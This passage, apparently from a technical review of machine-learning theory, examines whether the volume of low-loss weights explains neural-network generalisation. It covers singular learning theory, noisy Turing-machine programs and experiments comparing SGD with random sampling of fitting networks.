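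The fourth claim in Bushnaq's argument uses a stricter volume. The learner is Bayesian, with a uniform prior over the weights in a bounded box, and it predicts labels of 0 or 1. Choose any setting w\* in the box and any tolerance ε. Let C be −log₂ of the share of the box whose settings match w\* on every possible input, meaning that the log-probability of each label differs by at most ε bits. Then, after N labels,

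total expected error ≤ C + Nε + the total expected error of w\*.

The proof follows the one for programs, but integrates over weights instead of summing. The matching settings make up a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the box, and each loses at most ε bits per label compared with w\*.

For example, suppose that w\* has an average error of 0.05 bits on 10,000 labels, and that a share of 2⁻³⁰⁰ of the box matches it to within 0.01 bits. The learner's total error is then at most 300 + 100 + 500 = 900 bits. A smaller tolerance would reduce the middle term but increase the first, because fewer settings would match.

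Like the bound for programs, this one limits only the total error but doesn't require future inputs to resemble past ones. C has to cover inputs that never appeared in training, so it is at least as large as the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, which averages over the training distribution. Nobody knows how much larger it usually is. Bushnaq suggests reducing C by leaving out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness.

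Bushnaq then asks whether the prior over a network's weights resembles the prior over programs, and offers two conjectures:

1. A learner that averages over programs predicts almost as well as any given network. Its extra error is at most C for that network, plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus small terms for limited precision.
2. A learner that averages over network weights predicts almost as well as any given program. Its extra error is at most the length of the program, plus the cost of building a universal machine in the network's weights, plus a small term for precision.

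If both were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than switching programming languages. Bushnaq expects something like the first to hold, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The second is probably false for architectures in general, because a family of polynomials fits the definition of a network used here, and there is little reason to expect random polynomials to behave like random programs.

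The second conjecture may hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine, such as recurrent networks, or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for such transformers and ran into the problem of spare units again. Bits after END can take any values without doing harm, but it is hard to build a network whose unused weights can take any values without disturbing the calculation. Each attempted proof multiplied the program's length by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, the guaranteed probability of a 50-bit program would fall from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

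### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A Bayesian learner's preferences depend on its prior and its parameter-function map, and the general theorems establish little about either. The theorems apply equally to models that generalise badly.

Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that produces polynomials:

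f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the only training example, f(1) = 1. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower coefficient because more directions around it leave the function unchanged, even though most people would call the constant simpler.

The volumes in this example favour x⁴, but λ is the same for both functions. With only the one training example, λ is 1/2 at every solution, because changing θ₁ alone always changes f(1). If the data determined all five terms of the polynomial, λ would be 5/2 for both functions. A product of several weights that has to be near zero contributes 1/2 to λ, just as a single weight does. The extra weights add only logarithmic factors to the volume, as with the loss w₁²w₂². The function x⁴ has four more of these factors than the constant function, so its advantage grows like (log n)⁴, which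 is slower than any positive power of n.

The correction leaves the main argument intact, because one can design a model in which the more complicated function does have the lower coefficient. Daniel Murfet agreed in the discussion that such models exist, but replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. The size of the surrounding region affects only the bounded term.

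In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet also separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. He said the theory doesn't answer this, but reduces it to asking why networks have low coefficients, and low values of a related quantity called the singular fluctuation, on such data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and that studying the parameter-function map seemed like a faster way to an answer. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the contrast because research on that map can also count as learning theory for singular models.

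Another commenter argued that the polynomial model is unusual because its symmetries are the same everywhere. A ReLU network with one input computes a chain of straight pieces, and each unit sets the position of one bend. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and the point where they meet can move without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of this freedom. Skalse agreed that low coefficients probably go with simplicity in neural networks, but pointed out that this comes from how networks represent functions and doesn't follow from the general theorems. The wide network supports both sides, since its two-unit function has a much lower coefficient, but only because setting one weight to zero is enough to switch off a spare unit.

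Skalse also doubts that the most singular points, such as the centre of the cross in the third example, dominate in practice. The theory assumes that the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks lack. If the loss were the smaller of |w₁| and |w₂|, which is not analytic, the acceptable weights would still form a cross, but its arms would have constant width. The central square, where both weights are between −0.1 and 0.1, would hold about 10% of the acceptable volume, compared with 42% for the loss w₁²w₂² at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Even with an analytic loss, the volume can concentrate slowly at the centre. For w₁²w₂², the central square's share reaches only 69% at a tolerance of 10⁻¹².

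### How much data the limit needs

The theory's formulas become exact as the number of examples tends to infinity. In the 2023 discussion, Dmitry Vaintrob defended the theory against Skalse and thought realistic datasets were large enough to reveal at least approximate singularities. He was more concerned about the difference between Bayesian sampling and gradient descent, because networks that could generalise sometimes memorise instead.

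Vaintrob has since become more critical of the limit. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises two problems. In a network with many weights, the formula's error at finite n can be very large, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. The exact formula also requires an exact singularity. In the loss w₁² + 10⁻⁸w₂², for example, the second term doubles λ, although no dataset of ordinary size could detect it.

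Vaintrob's main example, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, is a network with one input, 128 tanh units, no biases and 256 weights, trained to output zero. Its output can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials of increasing degree. In a random network, their contributions shrink very quickly as the degree rises. At a moderate tolerance, only the first few contributions have to be close to zero, so few combinations of the weights matter. More of the polynomials become relevant as n grows.

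The post gives a theoretical coefficient of 64 and argues that an estimate could reach it only with an astronomical amount of data. In a sampling experiment, the estimate grew roughly with the square of log n. The free energy then grows like the cube of log n, rather than like log n, as in the theory's limit.

But the figure of 64 is too high. The reasoning behind it would give 1 for two hidden units, whose output is a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x). Suppose both incoming weights, b₁ and b₂, are smaller than ε^(1/6). For small z, tanh(z) is close to z − z³/3, so the output is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x plus terms of at most about √ε. Only the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ still has to be close to zero. Incoming weights this small take up a volume of about ε^(1/3), and the condition on the sum contributes another factor of ε^(1/3). The total volume is therefore about ε^(2/3), so λ is at most 2/3. The calculation above gives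 at most about 5.7 for 128 units.

This makes the gap between the theory's prediction and a realistic estimate much smaller than the post suggests. Slow convergence is still a problem, because the calculation for 128 units relies on incoming weights of about ε^(1/46), which shrink to 0.1 only when the tolerance ε is 10⁻⁴⁶.

Murfet thinks how much data the limit needs is an empirical question. He reports that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well with few examples in a small model, and considers it open whether this extends to large language models. Vaintrob accepts the formula for models with around 20 parameters and for some highly symmetric cases, including shallow networks with squaring units, which Cullen and colleagues used.

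Vaintrob also keeps the idea that a Bayesian learner's generalisation depends on the volume of low-loss weights, and he regards the estimator as a sound measure of that volume at a given tolerance. But he rejects the assumption that singularities mainly determine the volume. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes a calculation for another network in which the free energy comes mostly from the large number of units. Each unit's incoming weights behave like a separate draw from one fixed distribution, and no single singular point accounts for the volume.

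## Two Turing machines that compute the same function

The volume of weights around a solution depends on how a network computes its function, so two implementations of the same function can have different volumes. Ordinary programs have no such volume because they are discrete. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025; revised September 2026) constructs a continuous space that contains Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a long tape.

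### Codes with a chance of misreading

A Turing machine follows a table of instructions, with one instruction for each combination of its internal state and the symbol under its head. Each instruction has three entries: the symbol to write, the next state, and the direction to move (left, right or not at all). With three symbols and two states, there are six instructions with 18 possible versions each, which gives 18⁶, or about 34 million, possible tables.

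Murfet and Troiani replace each entry with a probability distribution. The entry "accept", for example, might become "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. A universal machine simulates the table and draws a new value every time it uses an entry. In an ordinary table, every wrong value has probability zero. Each of the six instructions has two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong directions, so the table has 30 probabilities of wrong values. These act as the equivalent of a network's weights.

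The loss is the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the inputs. Near a correct program, it has the same learning coefficient as the usual logarithmic loss, provided every answer has a tiny added chance of error.

Murfet and Troiani still regard ordinary tables as the real candidates for explaining data. They add the noise because running a program always carries some risk, perhaps an extremely small one, of misreading it. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) give a physical reason in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*. A computer stores a program as a state of matter, such as a magnetic memory, and that state always fluctuates slightly.

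### Two ways to detect an A

The example is detectA, a task that Clift and colleagues introduced. The machine receives a string of As and Bs and must accept it if it contains at least one A. The head starts on the first letter, the machine starts in the state "reject", and its answer is the state it is in after a fixed number of steps. Each cell in the last two columns gives the symbol to write, the next state and the move.

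| Symbol read | State | Stopping machine | Erasing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | blank, reject, stay | B, reject, right |
| blank | accept | blank, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A | reject | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A | accept | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| B | reject | B, reject, right | blank, reject, right |
| B | accept | B, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |

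The stopping machine moves right over the Bs until it finds an A or reaches the end of the string, and then stays in place. The erasing machine erases each letter it reads. After an A it moves off to the left, and if it finds no A it continues right past the end of the string, printing Bs. Given enough steps, the two machines are functionally equivalent. A person would probably write the stopping machine. The erasing machine came from a computer search that sampled tables from the posterior.

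### Thirty possible misreadings

Murfet and Troiani test the stopping machine on six strings, A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, and let it run for two steps. For each of the 30 misreadings, they count the ways in which a single occurrence can change the answer. For 24 of them there are none, for four different reasons:

- Ten belong to the instructions for reading a blank or a B in the state "accept". The machine never reaches these, because it accepts only on an A and then stays there.
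- Eight are wrong symbols or moves in the instructions for a blank in "reject" and an A in "accept". The machine uses these instructions only in its second and last step, when a wrong symbol or move comes too late to matter.
- Four are wrong symbols or moves in the instruction for an A in "reject". Once the machine has accepted, every instruction keeps it in "accept", whatever it reads next.
- Two are wrong symbols in the instruction for a B in "reject". The head moves away and doesn't come back.

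These results depend on the two-step limit. After reading the string B, the stopping machine's head is on a blank square. If an error made the machine write an A there, a third step would make it accept.

The other six misreadings can each change an answer by themselves. Let p₁ to p₆ be their probabilities.

| Probability | Instruction | Misreading | Answers it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | blank, reject | accepts | B |
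| p₂ | A, reject | rejects | BA |
| p₃ | A, accept | rejects | A, AB, AA |
| p₄ | B, reject | accepts | B, BA, BB (in two ways) |
| p₅ | B, reject | stays | BA (in two ways) |
| p₆ | B, reject | moves left | BA |

Some answers can go wrong in two ways because of how the universal machine works. At each step, it checks all six instructions in order against the current symbol and state. In the second step, it therefore needs the current state six times, and it recomputes the first step from new readings each time, so a single misreading in the first step affects only one of the six checks.

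On the string BB, for example, the machine can misread the next state directly in its second step. It can also misread the state in the first step, while checking the instruction for a B in "accept". That instruction then matches by mistake and overrides the correct one because it comes last in the table. If it came before the correct one, the machine could get BB wrong in only one way.

If the six strings are equally likely and the chances of misreading are small, the loss is approximately

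(1/6) × [3p₃² + (p₁ + p₄)² + (p₂ + p₄ + 2p₅ + p₆)² + (2p₄)²].

The six probabilities here form only four independent combinations because p₂, p₅ and p₆ all affect the same string, BA, so to second order the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions. Murfet and Troiani take this as evidence that the shape of the loss reflects the structure of the program. For example, p₃ has its own term because the machine uses the corresponding instruction only for strings that begin with A, while the other five misreadings affect only strings that begin with B.

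There is less freedom than the number four suggests, though, because a probability can't be negative. Raising p₅ by 0.01 and lowering p₂ by 0.02 would leave the loss unchanged, but at an ordinary table p₂ is already zero. Murfet and Troiani point out that such compensating changes lead out of the space of codes. Within the space, all six probabilities have to be small, and each adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient.

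### Which machine has more volume around it?

Only seven of the table's 18 entries matter for these tests: the next state in each of the six instructions, and the direction in the instruction for a B in "reject". If the machine reads these correctly, misreading any combination of the other entries cannot change an answer. The seven entries account for eight of the 30 directions in parameter space, and the remaining 22 are free. The coefficient is therefore at most 8/2 = 4, compared with 15 if all 30 directions mattered in the ordinary way.

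Clift and colleagues used the same kind of argument for detectA in general. They described a set of solutions with 14 free directions, which gives a coefficient of at most 8. They also estimated the coefficient by sampling, with strings of up to ten letters and ten steps, and got averages between 3.2 and 8.1.

The two machines have the same values in all seven entries that matter and differ only in the other eleven. This helps explain the erasing machine's odd behavior, because a random search does little to favor sensible values in entries that hardly affect the answer. In total, 3¹¹ = 177,147 tables share the seven entries and pass the two-step test, or one table in 192. Some of them are equivalent only in training, such as those that write an A on the first blank they find.

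Gradually raising the probability of each of the erasing machine's entries from 0 to 1 also turns the stopping machine into the erasing machine, without producing a wrong answer along the way. The two machines therefore belong to one connected set of solutions, like the reordered copies of a network with a spare unit.

Checking every combination of misreadings shows that both machines have a coefficient of exactly 4 on the two-step test. They differ only in multiplicity, and therefore in a logarithmic factor.

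After the erasing machine accepts an A, it moves left onto a blank. It uses its instructions for reading an A or a B in "accept" only if it moves the wrong way. So it answers correctly if either the next states in those two instructions or the direction of the move is right, provided the other entries that matter are right. Each alternative leaves 22 directions free. The two flat regions cross, as they do for the loss w₁²w₂², and the crossing adds a factor of log(1/ε) to the volume.

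The stopping machine stays on the square it just wrote, so the corresponding alternative works only if both the written symbol and the move are correct. This fixes two more directions, which makes the region too thin to add a logarithm.

A Bayesian learner therefore prefers the neighbourhood of the erasing machine by a factor that grows like log n, where n is the number of examples. The preference is very weak, since going from a thousand examples to a million only doubles the factor. The preferred machine is also the one most people would call less simple.

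Murfet and Troiani compare the two machines in only one direction, misreading with probability p₂, and find no difference there. Their general argument applies the free energy formula to two correct programs. These have equal losses, so their free energies differ only through the coefficients. They use the term structural Bayesianism for the view that the posterior can favour some internal structures over others even when the outputs are identical.

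The effect depends on the continuous space. With a uniform prior over the 34 million ordinary tables, the odds between two correct tables would always be 1 to 1. The noise can also change the odds between functions, because a function gains probability if misreading affects its programs less than it affects those of other functions.

### Programs that correct errors

A program might tolerate misreading because it checks its own work. Suppose a machine gives the right answer whenever at most C misreadings occur, and misreadings are possible in d directions. Murfet and Troiani's bound on the learning coefficient is then

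λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

It follows from a short calculation:

1. A wrong answer needs at least C + 1 misreadings. If each has a probability of at most p, the chance of a wrong answer is at most a constant times p^(C+1).
2. The loss squares this chance, so it is at most a constant times p^(2(C+1)).
3. To keep the loss below ε, it is enough to keep all d probabilities below about ε^(1/(2(C+1))).
4. The codes that meet this condition have a volume of about ε^(d/(2(C+1))), and the exponent is an upper limit on λ.

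With C = 0, the bound is d/2, as in an ordinary model. Murfet and Troiani apply it to the stopping machine, allowing misreadings only in the 24 directions where a single misreading does no harm. C is 1 here, so the bound is 6 instead of 12. C can't be 2, because two misreadings together can change an answer. For example, on the string A, the machine may write a B instead of an A in the first step, and then misread the instruction for a B in "accept" as "reject".

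The bound is correct but very loose in this case. Only two of the 24 directions matter: the next states for a blank and for a B in "accept". If the machine reads those two entries correctly, any number of misreadings in the other 22 directions are harmless, so the coefficient is at most 1. Most of the 24 misreadings are harmless because the machine never reaches the instruction, or reaches it too late. No check by the machine makes any of them harmless, so the example illustrates unused entries more than error correction.

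Error correction requires internal redundancy, such as running a program three times and taking a majority vote. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that voting can make a reliable machine from unreliable parts. In the noisy Turing machine, each run takes new readings, so the majority can be wrong only if at least two of the three runs contain misreadings.

Suppose a program has 40 directions that all matter in the ordinary way, which gives it a coefficient of 20. Running it three times and voting lowers this part to at most 10. If the instructions for repeating and voting add 10 directions, and errors there are not corrected, they add at most 5 to the coefficient, so the longer program's coefficient is at most 15. At a million examples, a difference of 5 amounts to about 100 bits, ignoring the constant term. If the added instructions needed 20 directions or more, the bound would no longer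 show an advantage.

### Simple and short

In *Simple versus Short*, a 2024 post, Murfet concluded that a Bayesian learner's preference for simplicity is more than a preference for short descriptions. If a program tolerates several misreadings of one symbol in its code, the loss rises more slowly as the chance of misreading that symbol grows, and the symbol adds less than the usual 1/2 to the coefficient. Murfet inferred that, all else being equal, the posterior will put more weight on programs that correct such errors.

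Length still matters, because a shorter program leaves more entries unused. Clift and colleagues proved that λ is at most half the number of instructions the program needs, multiplied by the combined number of states and symbols. A table with room for ten states instead of two would have 30 instructions with 13 directions each, and half the total number of directions would be 195. A program that needs only six of those instructions has a λ of at most 6 × 13/2 = 39. Like Bushnaq's bound on prediction error, this is only an upper limit.

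The problem with the 2024 argument is its condition "all else being equal". According to the post, majority voting adds only execution time. But the voting instructions are also code, and the machine can misread them too.

The 2026 revision of *Programs as Singularities* notes that no machine with at least two states can correct every error, because a misreading of the last state leaves no later step to repair it. Murfet and Troiani therefore prove their bound only for a chosen set of directions, and assume that no misreadings occur anywhere else. They leave open whether error correction can lower the total coefficient when the code that does the correcting can also fail. Ilir Çapuni and Péter Gács have designed Turing machines that withstand such faults under certain conditions, but nobody has worked out whether a design of this kind would lower the total coefficient despite its extra instructions.

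A Bayesian learner can therefore prefer a longer program to a shorter equivalent if errors occur only in the part that the longer program protects. It is unknown whether the learner would do so when any entry can have an error.

### Other encodings and neural networks

The geometry depends on both the program and the machine that runs it. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a built-in table instead of executing that part. Misreading the skipped instructions then has no effect, so the geometry no longer reflects their structure. For Kolmogorov complexity, a theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. Murfet and Troiani know of no similar theorem for the geometry and say it is unclear what one could state.

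The rule for drawing new readings is just as important. In an example that ignores the effect of the voting instructions, a single entry has a chance p of being misread. If the program has three separate copies of the entry, their chances of being misread are p, q and r.

| Design | Chance of a wrong answer | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| One run | p | 1/2 |
| Three runs and a vote, new reading each time | about 3p² | 1/4 |
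| Three runs and a vote, same reading each time | p | 1/2 |
| Three stored copies and a vote | about pq + pr + qr | 3/4 |

Repeating a run lowers the coefficient only if the machine reads the entry again each time. If it reuses its first reading, any error in that reading affects all three runs. Storing three copies protects against that, but the vote is correct only if at least two copies are, so the coefficient is higher than for a single copy.

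Neural networks resemble the last two designs more than the second. A weight keeps the same value throughout a calculation, so repeating the calculation cannot average out a change in the weight. A network would have to store its spare copies in separate weights. By the rough analogy in the table, majority voting would then reduce volume instead of increasing it.

A backup that takes over when the original fails does better than a vote, because only one of the two copies has to work. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore about pq. The contribution to λ stays at 1/2, but the volume gains a logarithmic factor. The weights that detect the failure would also add to λ.

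*Simple versus Short* suggests looking for error correction in "backup heads", attention heads in transformers that take over a job when researchers disable the head that normally does it. Murfet also speculates that a system trained by trial and error might correct its mistakes by controlling its surroundings, which would let it use a simpler strategy. This might connect the Bayesian preference for simplicity with goal-directed behaviour. Murfet offers both ideas as open problems, and nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction.

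## Whether trained networks land where implementations are most numerous

Volume predicts what a trained network will do only if training reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. To check this, researchers must estimate how often random weights that fit the data compute a given function, and how often gradient descent finds that function. They can do this only for small networks or with approximations.

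### Random networks on Boolean functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis sampled a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. It has about 2,000 weights and biases. The inputs have 128 possible combinations of values, so there are 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

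They drew between ten million and ten billion random settings of the weights, from Gaussian or uniform distributions, and counted how often each function appeared. The counts fitted Zipf's law, which gives the function of rank r a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the millionth about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. If the law holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can confirm the law over only about the first ten, so the rest is extrapolation.

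The common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of 128 outputs a great deal. The theory behind the experiment gives an upper limit on the probability of a function f,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. A complex function therefore cannot be common, but a simple one can still be rare. The limit is also compatible with a network that has no preference at all, so the experiment was needed to show that there is one.

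As in the wide network with spare units, most random networks are not simple. Under Zipf's law, the million most common functions have only about 16% of the total probability, and functions outside the top 10¹⁹ have about half. Each tenfold increase in rank adds the same 2.6%, because it brings in ten times as many functions as the previous increase, each about a tenth as likely.

### A million trained networks

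Valle-Pérez and colleagues derived a guarantee on the error rate by assuming that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, each time starting from new random weights and stopping as soon as it classified every image correctly. After each run, they recorded its labels for 100 test images.

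There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images, and only about one in 10²⁵ has three mistakes or fewer. Yet the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the SGD results and 90% of a million draws from the Bayesian posterior. The 913 labellings that both methods produced accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws.

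Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior explains most of why these networks generalise and that the training method has a smaller effect. They found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, made the most accurate labelling more likely under both methods. This supports their conclusion because only the architecture changed.

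The comparison has two weaknesses. Finding networks that fit 10,000 images by guess and check was infeasible, so the Bayesian draws came from a Gaussian process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Also, the networks averaged fewer than two mistakes each on the 100 test images, and Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent. The agreement about whole labellings could therefore come largely from agreement about which few images are difficult.

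### Guess and check in finite networks

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by running guess and check on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to separate two classes of images given 2 to 32 examples. They reported test accuracy comparable to that of SGD and proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well occupy more volume than those that don't.

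They had compared only networks with a similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. In their slides about the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledged that SGD would do much better than guess and check without this grouping, because guess and check mostly finds networks with a higher loss. They also tried larger training sets with other gradient-free methods, but these search step by step near the best weights found so far. They acknowledged in the slides that these methods' success doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

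In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced most of the similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for this network. This makes the network's outputs so large that once it classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are nearly zero, and SGD practically stops.

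Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks for each method. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the number of inputs each unit receives, SGD reached 96.3%. The change didn't improve guess and check, since multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change this network's answers.

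They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks fitted every training image, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The volume hypothesis therefore fails, at least in this setting, because SGD moved towards solutions that generalise well even though they took up a small share of the fitting volume in the same network.

### Larger training sets

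Sixteen images leave a great many functions that fit. Pakman and colleagues studied up to 600, using networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. They estimated the number of weight settings for each combination of training and test accuracy with the Wang–Landau algorithm:

1. Start with the same estimate g for every combination.
2. Propose flipping a few weights, and work out the accuracies of the new network.
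3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Raise the estimate for the current combination slightly, then return to step 2.

Each visit makes the walk less likely to return to the same combination, so the walk spreads to rare ones. As it comes to visit all combinations about equally often, Pakman and colleagues gradually shrink the adjustments in step 4, and the estimates become proportional to the true numbers of settings. Their random network is the most common kind that fits every training image. The table gives test accuracies for the smallest of their three designs, with ten classes of images.

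| Images | Training examples | Random fitting network | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across all designs, gradient-based training's lead fell from 17–30 percentage points at 30 examples to 5–14 points at 600. Most of the fall came before 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, the lead grew in four of the twelve comparisons.

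The trend also depends on how one measures the lead. On digits, the random network in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600, so its relative disadvantage grew. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results therefore don't establish that the two methods' error rates would converge with more data.

Pakman and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who adapted methods from molecular simulation to estimate volumes with larger training sets. In many of their models, the most common networks with low training loss generalised about as well as, or better than, networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one case this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) had earlier found that the most numerous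 solutions to a small spiral classification task had very high test accuracy, which rose with network depth.

The effect of adding width or depth seems to depend on the network and task. For Peleg and Hein, extra width helped SGD but left guess and check about the same, while extra depth hurt guess and check and either hurt SGD or made no difference. In Pakman and colleagues' networks, extra width slightly helped random sampling in five of six cases, and extra depth had mixed effects. Alexander and colleagues proved that, in a simplified family of networks, width can ruin guess and check and depth improves it.

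### The volume around one trained network

Another approach estimates the volume around a trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move away from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a fixed amount. They repeat this in many directions and convert the distances into a volume, measured as a probability under the distribution of starting weights.

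In a network with n weights, a direction that reaches twice as far contributes 2ⁿ times as much to the average, so a few rare directions make up nearly all the volume. Random directions almost always miss them, and the resulting estimate is typically too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for this in the average. They find these directions using records of past gradients that the training method Adam already keeps.

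The largest network Scherlis and Belrose studied was Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the chance of drawing a network with nearly the same predictions as one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or about 39 bits per weight. That is more than the 32 bits or fewer a computer usually uses to store a weight. Weights that have moved far from their likely starting values could account for part of the difference, but the true volume may also be much larger than the estimate. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are.

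The estimate also covers only one region, so it leaves out reordered copies of the network and any implementation with a different design. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a type of solution can have a large total volume if it has enough regions, even if each one is small. A small local volume therefore doesn't by itself count against the volume hypothesis.

Comparing two networks is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the normal way, and a second with an added penalty for doing well on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the second generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, until the order reversed at around 30,000 steps. At about the same time, the loss on the images used for the penalty diverged strongly from the loss on other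 held-out images.

Poor generalisation coincided with low volume here, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the second network reached its solution because of an added penalty, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training avoids such solutions because of their low volume. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the share of starting points that leads to each final behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that training produces it.

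### Architectures that prefer complex functions

Even where training follows volume, the result need not be a simple function. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated networks with random weights on a grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting patterns by their share of high frequencies (rapid changes from one point to the next), the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how well they compressed.

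Almost all random ReLU networks produced simple patterns, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Width made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, made complexity insensitive to weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does in transformers, raised complexity.

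Transformers, which combine these parts, produced sequences of low complexity when their weights were random, but Teney and colleagues could change this complexity by altering the architecture. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless for generalising.

These preferences persisted after training. The complexity of a random network correlated strongly with that of the same architecture once trained. An architecture that favours complex functions could even help, for example by making it easier to learn modular arithmetic or by making a network less likely to rely on the easiest clue in the data. The architecture therefore determines whether simple or complex functions are favoured, and the fact that some functions have more implementations than others doesn't alone guarantee a preference for simple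 ones.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied how strongly one architecture favours simple functions by changing the size of its starting weights. Large weights put the network in a "chaotic" regime, where it favours simple functions less strongly than in the "ordered" regime produced by small weights. They calculated the posterior for a set of Boolean tasks by combining the prior with an approximation of how well functions fit the data. The posterior accurately predicted the functions that SGD found.

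The chaotic networks show that a strong preference for simple functions may still be too weak for good generalisation. Suppose that about 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, each with prior probability proportional to 2^(−aK). If a is 1, all complexity levels have the same total probability, as under Zipf's law. If a is 0.8, a particular 20-bit function is still 2⁶⁴ times as likely as a particular 100-bit function. But there are 2⁸⁰ times as many 100-bit functions, so as a group they are about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as likely. Consistent with this, the 2023 version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that chaotic networks still favoured simple functions strongly compared with a uniform choice, yet generalised poorly even when the target was simple.

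### How training can override volume

Some of the difference between training and random sampling comes from how gradient descent moves. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁² + 4w₂²) and both weights start with the same spread around zero. After training time t, gradient descent with very small steps has multiplied w₁ by e⁻ᵗ and w₂ by e⁻⁴ᵗ. The spread of w₁ is then about 20 times that of w₂ at t = 1, and about 400 times at t = 2. In a Bayesian posterior with plenty of data, the ratio would be 2.

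Random noise can correct this under special conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) showed that SGD with a constant, suitably chosen step size can approximate sampling from the posterior near an optimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that the noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every point in parameter space. In practice, it is usually stronger in steep directions.

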